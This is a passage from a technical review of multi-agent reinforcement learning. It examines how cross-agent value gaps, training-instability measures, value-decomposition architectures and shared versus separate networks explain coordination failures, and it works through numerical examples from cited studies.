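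Gross and colleagues tested this method in four environments. In Simple Spread, two to six agents must cover the same number of landmarks without colliding. In Speaker Listener, one agent sends messages to guide another to the right landmark. The other two environments are a coin-collecting game and a game in which a knight and a wizard fight zombies. In each environment, they tested agents that shared a network, which they call centralised training, and agents with separate networks. They limited each method to 1,000 episodes and repeated every test 25 times.

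They counted an episode as a failure if its reward was in the lowest 5% for randomly chosen starting positions, so random testing has a failure rate of about 0.050 by construction. They also tried a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the starting positions that produced the lowest rewards. The table gives failures as a share of the episodes each method ran.

| Task and training | Random | Random, large gaps only | Genetic | Genetic, large gaps only |
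|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener, shared network | 0.050 | 0.109 | 0.080 | 0.182 |
| Speaker Listener, separate networks | 0.050 | 0.114 | 0.108 | 0.227 |
| Simple Spread with three agents, shared network | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.207 | 0.059 |
| Knight and wizard, shared network | 0.052 | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.052 |

In Speaker Listener with a shared network, combining the genetic algorithm with selection for large value gaps raised the failure rate from 0.050 to 0.182 and cut average reward by 36%, the largest fall in reward among the fully trained shared networks. Both methods contributed to the increase in failures. Selecting for large gaps slightly more than doubled the failure rate in both comparisons, from 0.050 to 0.109 among random starting positions and from 0.080 to 0.182 when added to the genetic algorithm.

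The knight and wizard game showed no useful effect. The agents' starting positions explain only 0.4% of the variation in reward, so a test based on the start has little to detect. With a shared network, 85% of failures in this game had no large gap at any point in the episode.

In three-agent Simple Spread with a shared network, large gaps marked starting positions that were less likely than average to end in failure, rather than more likely. Selecting those positions removed most of the genetic algorithm's advantage. The effect also varied with training length. In two-agent Simple Spread, selecting positions with large gaps lowered the failure rate to 0.027 for a shared network trained for 10 million steps, but raised it to 0.077 after 100 million. Gross and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate values earlier in training.

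A large cross-agent gap can arise even when both agents' estimates are accurate given what each one observes. For example, one robot may see that an aisle is blocked and expect a return of 20, while its partner cannot see the blockage and expects the usual 60. When agents share a network, their estimates can differ only if their inputs differ, because the weights are identical. In the two environments where Gross and colleagues tracked the gap throughout each episode, shared-network agents that failed were no more likely to exceed the threshold than those that succeeded. Agents with separate networks were about twice as likely to exceed it when they failed as when they succeeded.

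Agents can agree perfectly and still fail to coordinate. In the game that rewards two agents for choosing different actions, greedy agents that share one network and receive identical inputs always choose the same action and fail, even though their cross-agent gap is always zero.

Gross and colleagues concede that a low reward cannot be attributed to incompatible choices, so they also checked for visible signs of poor coordination. In two-agent Simple Spread with separate networks, collisions occurred in 48% of failed episodes and 22% of the others. In Speaker Listener with a shared network, the listener ended nearest the wrong landmark in 99% of failures, but also in 64% of the other episodes. However, one agent can cause either event alone. For example, a listener that misreads a clear message will go to the wrong landmark however well the speaker performs.

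Wide gaps may also partly reflect the difficulty of the starting position, because the same percentage error produces a larger absolute disagreement when agents expect large penalties. Comparing large and small gaps among starting positions with the same expected reward would help separate difficulty from disagreement.

In one episode that Gross and colleagues examined in detail, two agents that shared a network both had reward estimates of around −40. The estimates differed by 4.5, just above the threshold of 3.79, but the episode's total reward was −83. Discounting may explain some of that shortfall, since it shrinks distant penalties in the estimates but not in the final total. Even so, the error that the two estimates shared was much larger than the difference between them.

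### What to report about a gap

In a small environment, researchers can publish the gaps almost in full. Weng and Lee's network has only 32 input patterns, so a table of the signed gap and frequency for each pattern would show which action the agents preferred in each case. An average of the gaps that weights every pattern equally would show whether the network had changed or the agents had merely encountered different situations. In larger environments, researchers need to use the same sample of situations in every experiment and report the share of positive gaps and the spread of their sizes.

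The size of a gap must also be judged against a scale. Dividing the gap by the temperature shows how strongly it affects behaviour. Nagarajan and colleagues divide it by the absolute average of the action values, which helps when one algorithm produces much larger values than another. This *relative action gap* can mislead in a dilemma, because the average value falls when agents cooperate less. A gap of 0.25 is 0.3% of the average value when agents cooperate 80% of the time and 1.3% when they cooperate 20% of the time, although it affects each choice equally in both cases. Reporting the raw gap, the average value and the temperature avoids this problem.

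Measuring the gap throughout training would show whether it closed or never opened. The measurements should include how often the gap changes sign, since a steady average can hide constant reversals. Schaul and colleagues measure such changes by comparing the policies before and after an update. For softmax agents with two actions, their measure is the size of the change in the probability of cooperating, averaged over situations. At temperature 0.1, a reversal from +0.01 to −0.01 counts as 5 percentage points, while a reversal from +0.25 to −0.25 counts as 85.

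## How training instability is measured

Researchers look for optimisation instability by measuring the size of the action values, the errors and gradients used in each update, the spread of results across random seeds, and how much the policy changes over time. Other factors also affect all of these measures, and most reveal instability only if researchers record them during training.

### Values that grow too large

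Divergence is the easiest sign to check, because the rewards and the discount factor limit how large an accurate value can be. In the prisoner's dilemma with D = 0.25 and γ = 0.99, every reward lies between −0.25 and 1.25, so any estimated action value below −25 or above 125 is an error.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* reports whether value estimates stayed within a plausible range for deep Q-learning and several variants, on tasks where accurate values lie between −100 and 100. In some runs the estimates went far outside this range, though none diverged without limit. In many runs they rose quickly to unrealistic sizes and then shrank to plausible ones, so a check made only at the end of training would have missed the problem.

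### Noisy errors and gradients

The *temporal-difference error* (TD error) is the target in the Q-learning update minus the current estimate:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

If an agent's partners keep changing, its targets keep moving and its TD errors vary more. Small TD errors do not guarantee accurate values, however. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) shows that one set of values can have smaller expected errors than another in every situation without being closer to the true values in any of them. For example, if a network overestimates every value by 10 and γ is 0.99, the estimate is 10 too high and the target is 9.9 too high, so the TD error is off by only 0.1.

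A large variance in temporal-difference (TD) errors does not prove that training is unstable. A robot that always defects against a partner that chooses its action by coin toss earns 1.25 or 0 with equal probability. Even with exact value estimates and fixed policies, its TD errors will always have a standard deviation of 0.625. Conversely, an agent that has never found a reward can have tiny TD errors despite having learned nothing useful, because it has almost nothing to mispredict.

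Gradient variance measures how much the proposed weight changes differ from one another. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a study of language-model training, splits each batch of 64 trajectories into eight parts, computes a gradient for each part, and averages the gradients' squared distances from their mean. The paper uses the result only as a qualitative proxy.

Other researchers track only the gradient's length, or norm, which detects sudden failures. In *Dr. MAS* (2026), for example, the norm for one language-model agent in a team of three spiked above 80 before the computation broke down. But the norm leaves out direction, so this measure can miss interference entirely. Two updates of equal length that point in opposite directions cancel each other, yet the variance of their norms is zero.

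### Spread across runs and change over time

In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) separate variation over time within a training run, between runs, and between repeated trials of one finished policy. They measure the spread of the changes in performance from one evaluation to the next, so that steady improvement does not count as instability. They also track *drawdown*, the fall from the best performance so far, which detects a slow collapse made of many small drops.

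A wide spread of final results across seeds can come from unstable training or from stable runs that reach different outcomes. Runs of the Stag Hunt, for example, can settle on different equilibria and stay there. In *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes* (2026), where competing players choose positions along a line, the final positions were scattered partly because the players never stopped oscillating. Readers cannot distinguish these two cases from a plot of final results alone.

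Hussing and colleagues point out that runs with similar rewards may behave quite differently, so they compare action probabilities in the situations that the trained policies reach. Averaging over seeds hides even more, because swings in individual runs can cancel out. Suppose cooperation jumps between 20% and 80% independently in each of 30 runs. The average across runs stays near 50%, with a standard deviation over time of only about 5.5 points, so its curve looks settled.

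Measuring how much the policy changes avoids some of these problems, but a high rate of change does not by itself mean that other agents are causing it. Schaul and colleagues consider high-variance updates to deep networks the most likely cause of the reversals in their single-agent tests. A low rate may be temporary.

### Policies that cycle while values stay bounded

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player earns 1 if the coins match, the second earns 1 if they differ, and the loser earns 0. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time.

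Let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second player show heads. Smooth Q-learning without exploration changes them at the rates

ẋ = x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

ẏ = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x)

with the learning speed set to 1. Multiplying out the derivatives shows that the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) never changes. At the equilibrium the product is 0.0625. If the players start with x at 0.8 and y at 0.5, it is 0.04, so they can never reach the equilibrium. The second player moves towards tails to avoid matching, and the first follows. They pass through x = 0.5 and y = 0.2, then x = 0.2 and y = 0.5, then x = 0.5 and y = 0.8, and return to where they began.

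The values do not reveal this. If the players count only the current round, every action value on this cycle stays between 0.2 and 0.8. The players' total reward is 1 in every round, so its curve is flat. Each player also shows heads half the time on average over a full cycle, as at the equilibrium.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, show that the gap between two accurate action values cannot exceed twice the largest reward divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. This limit holds whatever the policies do, so bounded values are not evidence that policies have settled. They also study a matching pennies game with two states, in which the first player wins by matching in one state and by differing in the other. The state switches whenever the first player shows heads. Without exploration, learning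 runs in closed cycles when γ is 0. At γ = 0.95 it becomes chaotic, and changing the starting probabilities by 0.001 eventually leads to very different policies. With a small bonus for randomness, learning converged from all ten starting points tested.

A prisoner's dilemma can also produce cycles. In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) studied two agents that stored their values in tables and had no memory of past rounds. The temperature was 1, the payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the discount factor γ was 0.8, so accurate values could not exceed 25. In one run, the agents started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. They appeared to settle on mutual cooperation for about two million steps, then began to oscillate indefinitely.

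The oscillations arise because an agent updates only the value of the action it takes. An agent that nearly always defects rarely updates its value for cooperating, so that value becomes outdated. When updates eventually correct it, the agent cooperates more often. Its partner can then earn more, but because the partner mostly defects, the increase mainly raises its value for defecting. The partner therefore defects even more, and the roles reverse. At this temperature, Goll and colleagues find that the oscillations begin once γ exceeds about 0.75. A test for policy change during the first million steps would have shown a stable, cooperative pair.

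Tuning cannot always remove such behaviour. Garrido-Merchán cites a theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell that when agents know only their own payoffs and remember one round, no fixed learning rule is certain to reach a pure equilibrium (one without random choice) in every game that has one. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) identifies cycles that attract nearby policies, so a small disturbance does not end them.

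Agents can earn more by cycling than they would at equilibrium. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023) examines two games where earlier work had found this. More exploration made Q-learning converge in these games but lowered the agents' combined reward. Showing that training was unstable therefore doesn't show that the instability caused a poor result.

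### What Weng and Lee's checks can rule out

Weng and Lee cite bounded action values, smooth trends and sweeps over many settings as evidence that training was stable. They measured the values after switching learning off. Under Chan and colleagues' scheme, this measures the finished policy, not how the policy behaved during training.

The check shows that training did not end with runaway values. But such values were unlikely anyway, because the design limited the length of every gradient and used a loss function that reduces the influence of large errors.

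The action gap shrank smoothly from one exploration setting to the next, but each point averages 30 separately trained runs, so the plot does not show whether any single run had settled.

The sweeps did not vary the learning rate. The choice of optimiser affected cooperation. With weak exploration, AdamW led to more cooperation than Adam, while RMSprop led to little cooperation at any exploration strength. The decline appeared in every setting tested, but this does not rule out a cycle, because a cycle can persist when the learning rule changes. In the influencer's game, for example, oscillations appeared under both Q-learning and gradient ascent.

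Some theory supports their conclusion. Exploration often damps cycles, so strong exploration should make them less likely. But exploration weakens as the temperature falls during training, and their γ of 0.99 is well above the level at which Goll and colleagues' agents began to oscillate. Those agents were tabular and had no memory, so that threshold may not apply here.

Measurements taken throughout training would do much to show whether learning is stable, but they have to cover a long period. Geng, Barfuss and Chen, in *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*, find that with small learning rates the pattern of interactions settles quickly while the action values drift slowly. Training can therefore look steady over a short period while the agents are still learning.

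### Grid navigation and kernel drift

Azusa Yamaguchi reached the opposite diagnosis with a similar learner in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Agents on a square grid all try to reach the same goal. Each earns 1 on arrival and loses 0.005 per step, so unlike a defector in the prisoner's dilemma, no agent gains from another's failure.

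The experiment covers 19 combinations of grid size and density. The grids are 8, 16, 24 or 32 cells wide, and teams range from 2 to 288 agents, or about 3% to 50% of the number of cells. Each combination has 50 seeds and up to 1,500 training episodes. The exploration rate starts at 100% and falls to its floor of 1% after about 230 episodes, so exploration explains little of what happens late in training.

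Yamaguchi measures success as the share of test episodes in which every agent reaches the goal. The stability index is

S = 1 − v / v_max

where v is the variance of the TD errors during training and v_max is the largest variance in any combination. The maps of both measures use the last quarter of training.

| Regime | Where it occurs | Success and stability | Behaviour over time |
|---|---|---|---|
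| Coordinated | Small, sparse grids | Both high | Arrival times quickly draw together |
| Fragile | Between the other two | Both near the dividing thresholds | Coordination repeatedly collapses and recovers |
| Jammed or disordered | Large or crowded grids | Success near zero, stability low | Agents lock into poor patterns, or gradients become erratic late in training |

Yamaguchi attributes the instability to *kernel drift*, a form of the moving target problem in which an agent's effective transition kernel changes over time. This kernel gives the probability of each next situation after each of the agent's own actions, averaged over what the other agents do. For example, a step towards a cell might succeed 90% of the time when the other agents rarely enter it, but only 40% of the time once they learn to pass through it.

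The best evidence for instability is how coordination changed over time. With 18 agents on the grid 24 cells wide, it repeatedly broke down and recovered, whereas with 16 agents on the grid 16 cells wide it steadily improved. The index is less convincing, because Yamaguchi does not measure kernel drift directly and TD errors can vary without it. For example, if other agents sometimes block the final step to the goal, so that it succeeds with a fixed probability p, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.05 when p is 0.05 or 0.95, so partial success alone can make a system look unstable.

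The index also depends on which combinations the study includes. A combination with half the largest variance scores 0.5, but adding a much noisier combination would push that score towards 1. The boundaries between regimes depend on similar choices. Yamaguchi sets a threshold at the 60th percentile of each measure, calculates each combination's distance from the point where the thresholds meet, and draws boundaries where this distance is about 0.4. A smooth decline from high to low values on both measures can pass close to that point and cross a boundary twice, so the "double instability ridge" in the results is not in itself evidence of a sharp transition.

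A team's success rate falls as the team grows, even if each agent learns equally well. If every agent independently reaches the goal 99% of the time, a team of 2 succeeds in 98% of episodes and a team of 288 in less than 6%. Larger teams may also learn less from each experience. If the network trains on one batch of 64 transitions per step, a transition from a team of 2 enters 32 batches on average, while most transitions from a team of 288 enter none. Insufficient training could then cause part of the decline that Yamaguchi attributes to drift.

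The paper's accounts of the errors are hard to reconcile. According to the main text, stability falls as grids grow. In the appendix, however, TD variance is larger and more changeable on the two smaller grids, and small and often nearly flat on the two larger ones, which should give the larger grids higher stability scores. Some of the conflict may arise because the appendix covers whole training runs, while the maps cover only the last quarter. An index based on gradient norms gives blurrier boundaries and drops sharply at a different density. Yamaguchi prefers the TD index because gradient norms also depend on the optimiser and the shape of the loss.

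### Removing the agents' identities

Yamaguchi removed the labels that identify agents from the network's input in an ablation with 25 seeds, run only on the two smaller grids. The variance of the TD errors stayed low after an early peak, and the three regimes disappeared. Removing the drift did not lead the agents to coordinate, even at densities where labelled agents had coordinated well, which suggests that drift was not the only obstacle.

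Whether the instability vanished depends on the measure. According to the paper's discussion, TD variance and gradient variance were both low and flat without labels. But its appendix reports that the gradients became several times larger and that their variance rose steeply before slowly declining. Yamaguchi concludes there that noisy updates had replaced drift as the main source of instability.

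Removing labels may make agents' effective kernels alike, because the agents then follow the same rule, but it does not necessarily eliminate drift. The rule still changes as the network learns, and the kernels change with it. For example, if a shared policy goes from entering a cell 10% of the time to 60%, every agent faces the same new obstacle.

The low TD variance may instead result from failure, since agents that seldom reach the goal have few large rewards to mispredict. The agents could be failing because they lack information. If the rest of the input shows the whole grid without marking the agent's own position, an unlabelled agent cannot tell which position is its own. If the input marks that position, the network can still direct each agent to the goal, and the loss of coordination needs another explanation. Yamaguchi's description of the method does not specify whether the input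 marks the agent's position.

### Opposite diagnoses of two similar learners

Yamaguchi calls the agents independent because no central evaluator or combined team value links them, but they all share one Double DQN, a variant of DQN in which the current network picks the next action and the target network estimates that action's value. Weng and Lee's agents also share one Double DQN.

| | Weng and Lee | Yamaguchi |
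|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours | Reaching one goal on a grid |
| **Agents** | 900 in the main experiment | 2 to 288 |
| **Replay buffer** | One, with 90,000 transitions | One, with 100,000 transitions |
| **Agent labels** | No | Yes |
| **What varies** | Exploration and payoffs | Grid size and density |
| **Evidence on stability** | Action values after training | TD errors and gradients during training |
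| **Diagnosis** | Representation | Instability |

Differences between the tasks could explain part of the disagreement. Only the dilemma rewards an agent for exploiting others, and only the navigation study varies crowding, so each diagnosis could be right for its own system.

The two papers could also disagree only because they measure instability differently. In Yamaguchi's experiment the average TD error soon approached zero in every combination, so Weng and Lee's check for runaway values at the end of training would probably have found none, and the training would have counted as stable. Conversely, Yamaguchi's index would tend to show instability in Weng and Lee's system as exploration rose. With D at 0.25, the variance of an agent's reward from its four neighbours is about 0.02 if each independently cooperates 95% of the time, and 0.10 if each does so half the time. Exploration can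 therefore raise the variance of the TD errors fivefold even if no policy is changing.

Neither study tested the other's explanation. Yamaguchi did not train separate networks, so interference between agents could have contributed to the fluctuations. Weng and Lee did not report how their policies changed during training. Weng and Lee added information about the stage of training to the network's input and took the improvement as evidence of a representational failure, while Yamaguchi removed the labels from the input and took the loss of structure as evidence of kernel drift. Changing the input affects both what a network can tell apart and how its agents behave towards one another as they learn, so neither result identifies the cause by itself.

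## What changing the network's architecture can show

An experimenter can also change the network while keeping the rewards and the input the same. If the agents share a reward, their incentives don't conflict, so when one architecture cooperates and another fails, the cause must be what the networks can represent or how they learn. These two causes are harder to tell apart, because a new architecture usually changes the course of training as well.

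### Team values built from individual values

The simplest value decomposition method, the value-decomposition network (VDN), adds the agents' separate values to get the value of their joint action. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) replaces the sum with a mixing network whose weights cannot be negative. The mixing can be nonlinear and can depend on the state of the whole environment, but raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value. If each agent picks its own highest-valued action, the resulting joint action therefore has the highest team value.

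This convenience restricts what QMIX can represent. Suppose the first agent's value for action A is at least as high as its value for action B. Since the mixture never falls when an agent's value rises, the team value of A must be at least that of B whatever the second agent does. If A is actually better when the second agent plays A and worse when it plays B, no mixture can rank the two actions correctly in both cases. QMIX therefore cannot represent a game in which one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment. It can represent dependence on another agent's earlier actions if the first agent can observe them.

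Rashid and colleagues built a two-step game to show how such restrictions affect behaviour. The first agent's opening move decides which of two games the pair plays next. One game always gives a reward of 7. In the other, the reward is 8 if both agents choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. QMIX can represent this second game because choosing B is always better, but VDN cannot because the reward is not a sum of separate values for each agent. The agents acted entirely at random during training so that they would see every outcome.

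When agents act at random, the sum of per-agent values that best fits the second game's rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 8 gives −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5. VDN learned values close to these, with 6.51 for the best pair of actions. Its agents therefore chose the first game, which guarantees 7. QMIX learned the correct values and earned 8. VDN's agents would have played the second game correctly had they entered it, so the harm came from undervaluing that game when choosing between the two.

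A single round of the warehouse dilemma would not expose either restriction. If the robots learned from their summed reward, each cooperating robot would add exactly 1 to it, and VDN can represent that sum perfectly.

### Larger networks with the same restriction

More expressive methods often have more parameters, so if they perform better, the cause may be the network's size rather than its form. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) controlled for size in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*. They used a game in which two agents each choose among three actions. The reward is 8 if both choose the first action, −12 if only one does and 0 if neither does. They enlarged VDN and QMIX until both had about as many parameters as QPLEX, a later method that can represent this game.

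| | Both choose the first action | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True reward** | 8 | −12 | 0 |
| **VDN** | −6.23 | −4.90 | −3.57 |
| **Larger VDN** | −6.24 | −4.90 | −3.57 |
| **QMIX** | −7.98 | −7.98 | 0.00 |
| **Larger QMIX** | −8.03 | −8.03 | −0.01 |
| **QPLEX** | 7.98 | about −12.1 | about 0 |

The extra parameters made almost no difference because VDN was already very close to the best additive fit. With the nine combinations of actions weighted equally, that fit has the values −6.22, −4.89 and −3.56, and both versions of VDN came within about 0.02 of them.

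As in the different-actions game, agents can still follow the cooperative policy when the team values are wrong. Two agents that each value the first action at 1 and the others at 0 will choose the best pair, and both methods can represent those values. Whether the limit on representation leads to bad actions depends on which of the representable values training produces.

For VDN, that depends on the data. Wang and colleagues prove that when agents choose independently, VDN ranks an agent's actions by their average reward against the partner actions in the data. If each agent picks the first action with probability q, that action averages 8q − 12(1 − q) and each of the others averages −12q. VDN therefore ranks the first action higher once q exceeds 0.375, which is only slightly above the one third that random choice gives. Independent learners go wrong in the Climb Game by relying on the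 same kind of average, so here a limit on representation produces the same error as relative overgeneralisation.

QMIX's monotonic form, to which Wang and colleagues attribute its wrong choice, can also represent a value of 8 for the best pair of actions and −6 for every other pair. If all nine combinations count equally, as VDN's values suggest they did, this solution has a total squared error of 288, against 320 for the one QMIX learned. QMIX could therefore have fitted the rewards more closely and chosen the right actions. Early in training, the first action has the lower average reward, −5.33 against −4, so QMIX may have ranked it last and then been unable to reverse the ranking. That would be a training failure within a restricted architecture, and enlarging the network does not test for it.

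The same paper describes a case where anyone checking for runaway values would mistake limited representation for unstable training. In a game with two states and two agents, VDN's values grew without bound when the data came from random actions. QPLEX and QTRAN, which can represent a wider range of team values, did not diverge on the same task. QMIX did, until the researchers replaced the activation function in its network. Collecting data with mostly greedy actions also kept VDN stable, so changing either the architecture or the data was enough to prevent divergence.

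When Wang and colleagues trained on recorded games of StarCraft II, a larger VDN did better on some easy maps but not fundamentally better on harder ones. Enlarging QMIX had little effect.

These results apply to the methods of 2017 and 2018. Later work addressed the restriction in two ways. QTRAN and QPLEX keep only the requirement that the agents' individual best actions make up the best joint action, which is enough to represent any game with a single best combination of actions. QTRAN only approximates this requirement, because enforcing it exactly is computationally intractable, whereas QPLEX builds it into the network. Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic form but gives more weight in training to the actions the agents currently prefer.

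### A network that could represent the game but did not learn it

Castellini and colleagues compared factored values with a single joint network that has a separate output for every combination of actions. In their Climb Game, six agents with three actions each have 729 combinations, and the joint network can represent any set of values for them. The researchers drew 100,000 combinations uniformly at random, which rules out poor exploration as a cause of failure. The rewards stayed fixed during training.

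The joint network still usually missed the best combination. Each miss gives a loss of 3, and the average loss over ten runs was 2.70, which matches nine misses and one success. A set of small networks, one for each pair of agents, found the best combination in every run.

The amount of data behind each output probably explains much of this. In 100,000 draws, a given combination of all six agents' actions appears about 137 times, while a given combination for one pair appears about 11,100 times. In two games with only 64 combinations, each combination appeared about 1,560 times, and the joint network identified every best one. It therefore seems to have failed in the Climb Game because it had too little training for its number of outputs. An experimenter who saw only that the pairwise networks did better might have wrongly concluded that the joint network lacked capacity.

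Fitting the rewards more closely did not guarantee better choices either. Networks for every group of three agents can represent everything that the pairwise networks can, and their average error was lower, at 0.17 against 0.25, but they gave the best combination of actions a large negative value. Castellini and colleagues suggest that this error let the networks fit the other combinations better. The best combination had little effect on the average error because it was one of 729, even though it was the only one that mattered for the team's choice.

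The result reversed in another of their games, where six agents earn a reward only if exactly one of them sends a message. The joint network learned this perfectly, but every factored version gave the highest value to all six staying silent, which earns nothing. Against partners that choose at random, staying silent succeeds five times as often as sending, and the factored networks applied that advantage even when everyone is silent. Swapping joint and factored networks can therefore reveal a shortage of data in one game and a limit on the values a network can represent in another.

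### Conflicting updates in a shared network

Tessera and colleagues tested whether agents that share a network can learn different behaviours. Besides the different-actions game, they used a same-action game, which pays the full reward of 1 only when all agents choose the same action. Each team plays ten steps, and every agent sees all the agents' actions from the previous step. With more than two agents, each agent's reward depends on its own action, so the reward is no longer strictly common. Still, no agent can gain by deviating from the best outcome, because everyone already earns the maximum there.

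The last column of the table adds what agents would earn on average by choosing independently at random.

| Game | Agents | Separate networks | Shared network | Shared network with identity labels | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different actions | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Different actions | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Same action | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Same action | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

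In the different-actions game, a team's average reward is the number of different actions it uses divided by the number of agents. Sixteen agents with labels and a shared network therefore used only about two different actions, while sixteen with separate networks used about ten, which is also what random choice would give. In both games, sixteen agents with separate networks did no better than random choice, so their advantage over the shared network does not show that they had learned to specialise. The two-agent result is better evidence of specialisation, because 0.88 is above the random score.

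The labelled network scored well below random choice, and this failure still needs explaining. The network could certainly represent a solution, because labels let it assign a different action to each agent and ignore what happened in the previous step. In a one-step version of the game, labelled shared networks came close to the best possible score with up to 32 agents.

In the most informative ablation, hiding the previous actions from the labelled network raised its score in the different-actions game at every team size. The published parameter counts imply that both versions had the same number of hidden units, so the full network could have represented any policy the smaller one could by setting its weights on the previous actions to zero. Training therefore led the full network to a worse policy than others it could represent.

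Tessera and colleagues attribute this to the conflict between agents' updates, which almost disappeared along with the previous actions. They measured it by the cosine similarity between two agents' updates, gᵢ and gⱼ:

cos(gᵢ, gⱼ) = gᵢ · gⱼ / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖gⱼ‖)

If two agents' updates to a pair of weights are (3, 1) and (−3, 1), their cosine similarity is −0.8. Their sum is (0, 2), so the opposing changes to the first weight cancel. If the updates are (3, 0) and (0, 1), their similarity is 0 and their sum, (3, 1), keeps both changes.

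The conflict may arise because all agents see the same previous actions and so process them with the same weights. An update to those weights that makes one agent more likely to choose the third action does the same for every other agent. Each agent's label, in contrast, has its own weights in the first layer, so adjusting them doesn't change the weights for the other agents' labels.

But hiding the observations changed more than the conflict. With sixteen agents, it cut the network from 18,512 parameters to 2,128. It also stopped one agent's action from altering the others' input at the next step. A smaller and steadier learning problem might have raised the score by itself.

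Tessera and colleagues therefore designed an architecture that keeps the observations. A *hypernetwork* is a network that outputs the weights of another network. Theirs takes an agent's label and produces that agent's policy network, which then receives only the observations. The update to the hypernetwork's weights ψ has the form

∇J(ψ) = Σᵢ Jᵢ Zᵢ

Here Zᵢ is the average change to agent i's own policy calculated from its experience, and Jᵢ converts it into a change to the hypernetwork. Jᵢ depends only on the agent's label and the current weights, so random variation in the agent's observations enters only through Zᵢ. The agents' contributions are still added together, so the design can reduce conflict but not rule it out.

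The researchers tested this design in Dispersion, where four agents have to collect four different pieces of food. The hypernetworks performed as well as separate networks, while ordinary shared networks with labels performed worse. Neither enlarging the shared networks to the same number of parameters nor doubling the training time for one of them closed the gap. Performance dropped when they fed the observations into the hypernetwork together with the labels. This comparison is stronger than one that hides the observations, because the agents lose no information.

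A hypernetwork with no hidden layer and no shared bias amounts to training separate networks, because each label selects its own set of weights. Evidence for a middle way between sharing and separation therefore has to come from the version with hidden layers, whose agents do share weights. That version also performed well in Dispersion.

Another of their experiments varied how many different behaviours the task required while keeping the number of agents fixed. In Blind-Particle Spread, each agent has to reach a landmark of its own colour but cannot see that colour, so agents with different colours need different policies. With 30 agents and three colours, the shared network with labels scored −430 and separate networks scored −415, a difference within the range of error. With five colours and the same amount of sharing, the shared network fell to −835, but the task was no harder for separate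 networks, which scored −403. A third method, which let only similar agents share a network, scored −422.

This is good evidence that sharing is harmful when agents need different policies. It is weaker evidence about a prisoner's dilemma, where every agent could follow the same reciprocal rule. Interference there would have to come from the different situations that agents meet, as Weng and Lee propose, not from the number of roles.

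### Network size when incentives conflict

In all these experiments, the agents have no incentive to exploit one another. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), by Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, introduced two games in which agents can have that incentive and need some skill to cooperate or defect. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other player. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. A wolf can catch it alone, but both earn more if they are close together when one catches it.

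*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* found that larger networks led to more defection in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, because in both games greater capacity favoured the behaviour that was harder to learn. A player in Gathering can collect apples while ignoring its opponent, but must track and aim at a moving opponent to remove it. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simpler than hunting together, which requires close coordination. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* concludes that a model of a social dilemma should include how difficult each strategy is to learn as well as its rewards.

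The usual prediction that architecture has no effect under an incentive conflict therefore holds only if the agents can already find their best responses. A small network may cooperate in Gathering only because it has not learned to attack. If a larger one then defects, its better representation has let it act on an incentive that was already there. In Wolfpack, cooperation can rise with network size even when some temptation to defect remains, so such a rise does not show that the small network was the whole problem. The rewards there depend on the capture radius and the bonus for hunting together, and the payoffs measured from trained agents included prisoner's dilemmas as well as stag hunts.

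An experimenter cannot treat more cooperation in a dilemma as a sign of a better network, because an agent that learns more effectively may earn more for itself while the group earns less. When agents share a reward, a higher score does mean that they have done better at what they were trained to do.

### What else changes with the architecture

Splitting or merging networks changes how much data each one receives. A network shared by sixteen agents receives all sixteen agents' experience at every step, while a separate network receives only one agent's. This could explain why sixteen separate networks scored no better than chance in the same-action game after 10,000 training steps. Tessera and colleagues kept the total number of parameters roughly equal, at 17,728 for the sixteen separate networks and 18,512 for the labelled shared one. Each separate network therefore had only 1,108 parameters,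 so it differed from the shared network in size as well as data. Training the separate networks for longer would show how much of the gap comes from the shortage of data.

Sharing a network between agents can change the effective learning rate even when the learning-rate setting stays the same. If a shared network averages its errors over sixteen agents, a weight that only one agent's label activates receives a sixteenth of the update it would get in that agent's own network. If the network sums the errors instead, that weight receives the same update as in the agent's own network, but a weight that all the agents use can receive an update sixteen times as large. Tessera and colleagues list a single learning rate of 0.01 for every network in their two games, so differences in the effective rate could account for some of the difference between shared and separate networks. They are a poor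 explanation for the effect of hiding the observations, since both of those networks shared their weights among the same number of agents.

The learning rate can also affect how much better one architecture appears than another. In a combat game with 20 agents, the best hypernetwork won 18% of its games at a learning rate of 0.0001, compared with 11% for the ordinary shared network. At 0.0005, they won 45% and 42%. The hypernetwork seems to have a clear relative advantage at the lower rate, but the two are almost level at the higher one.

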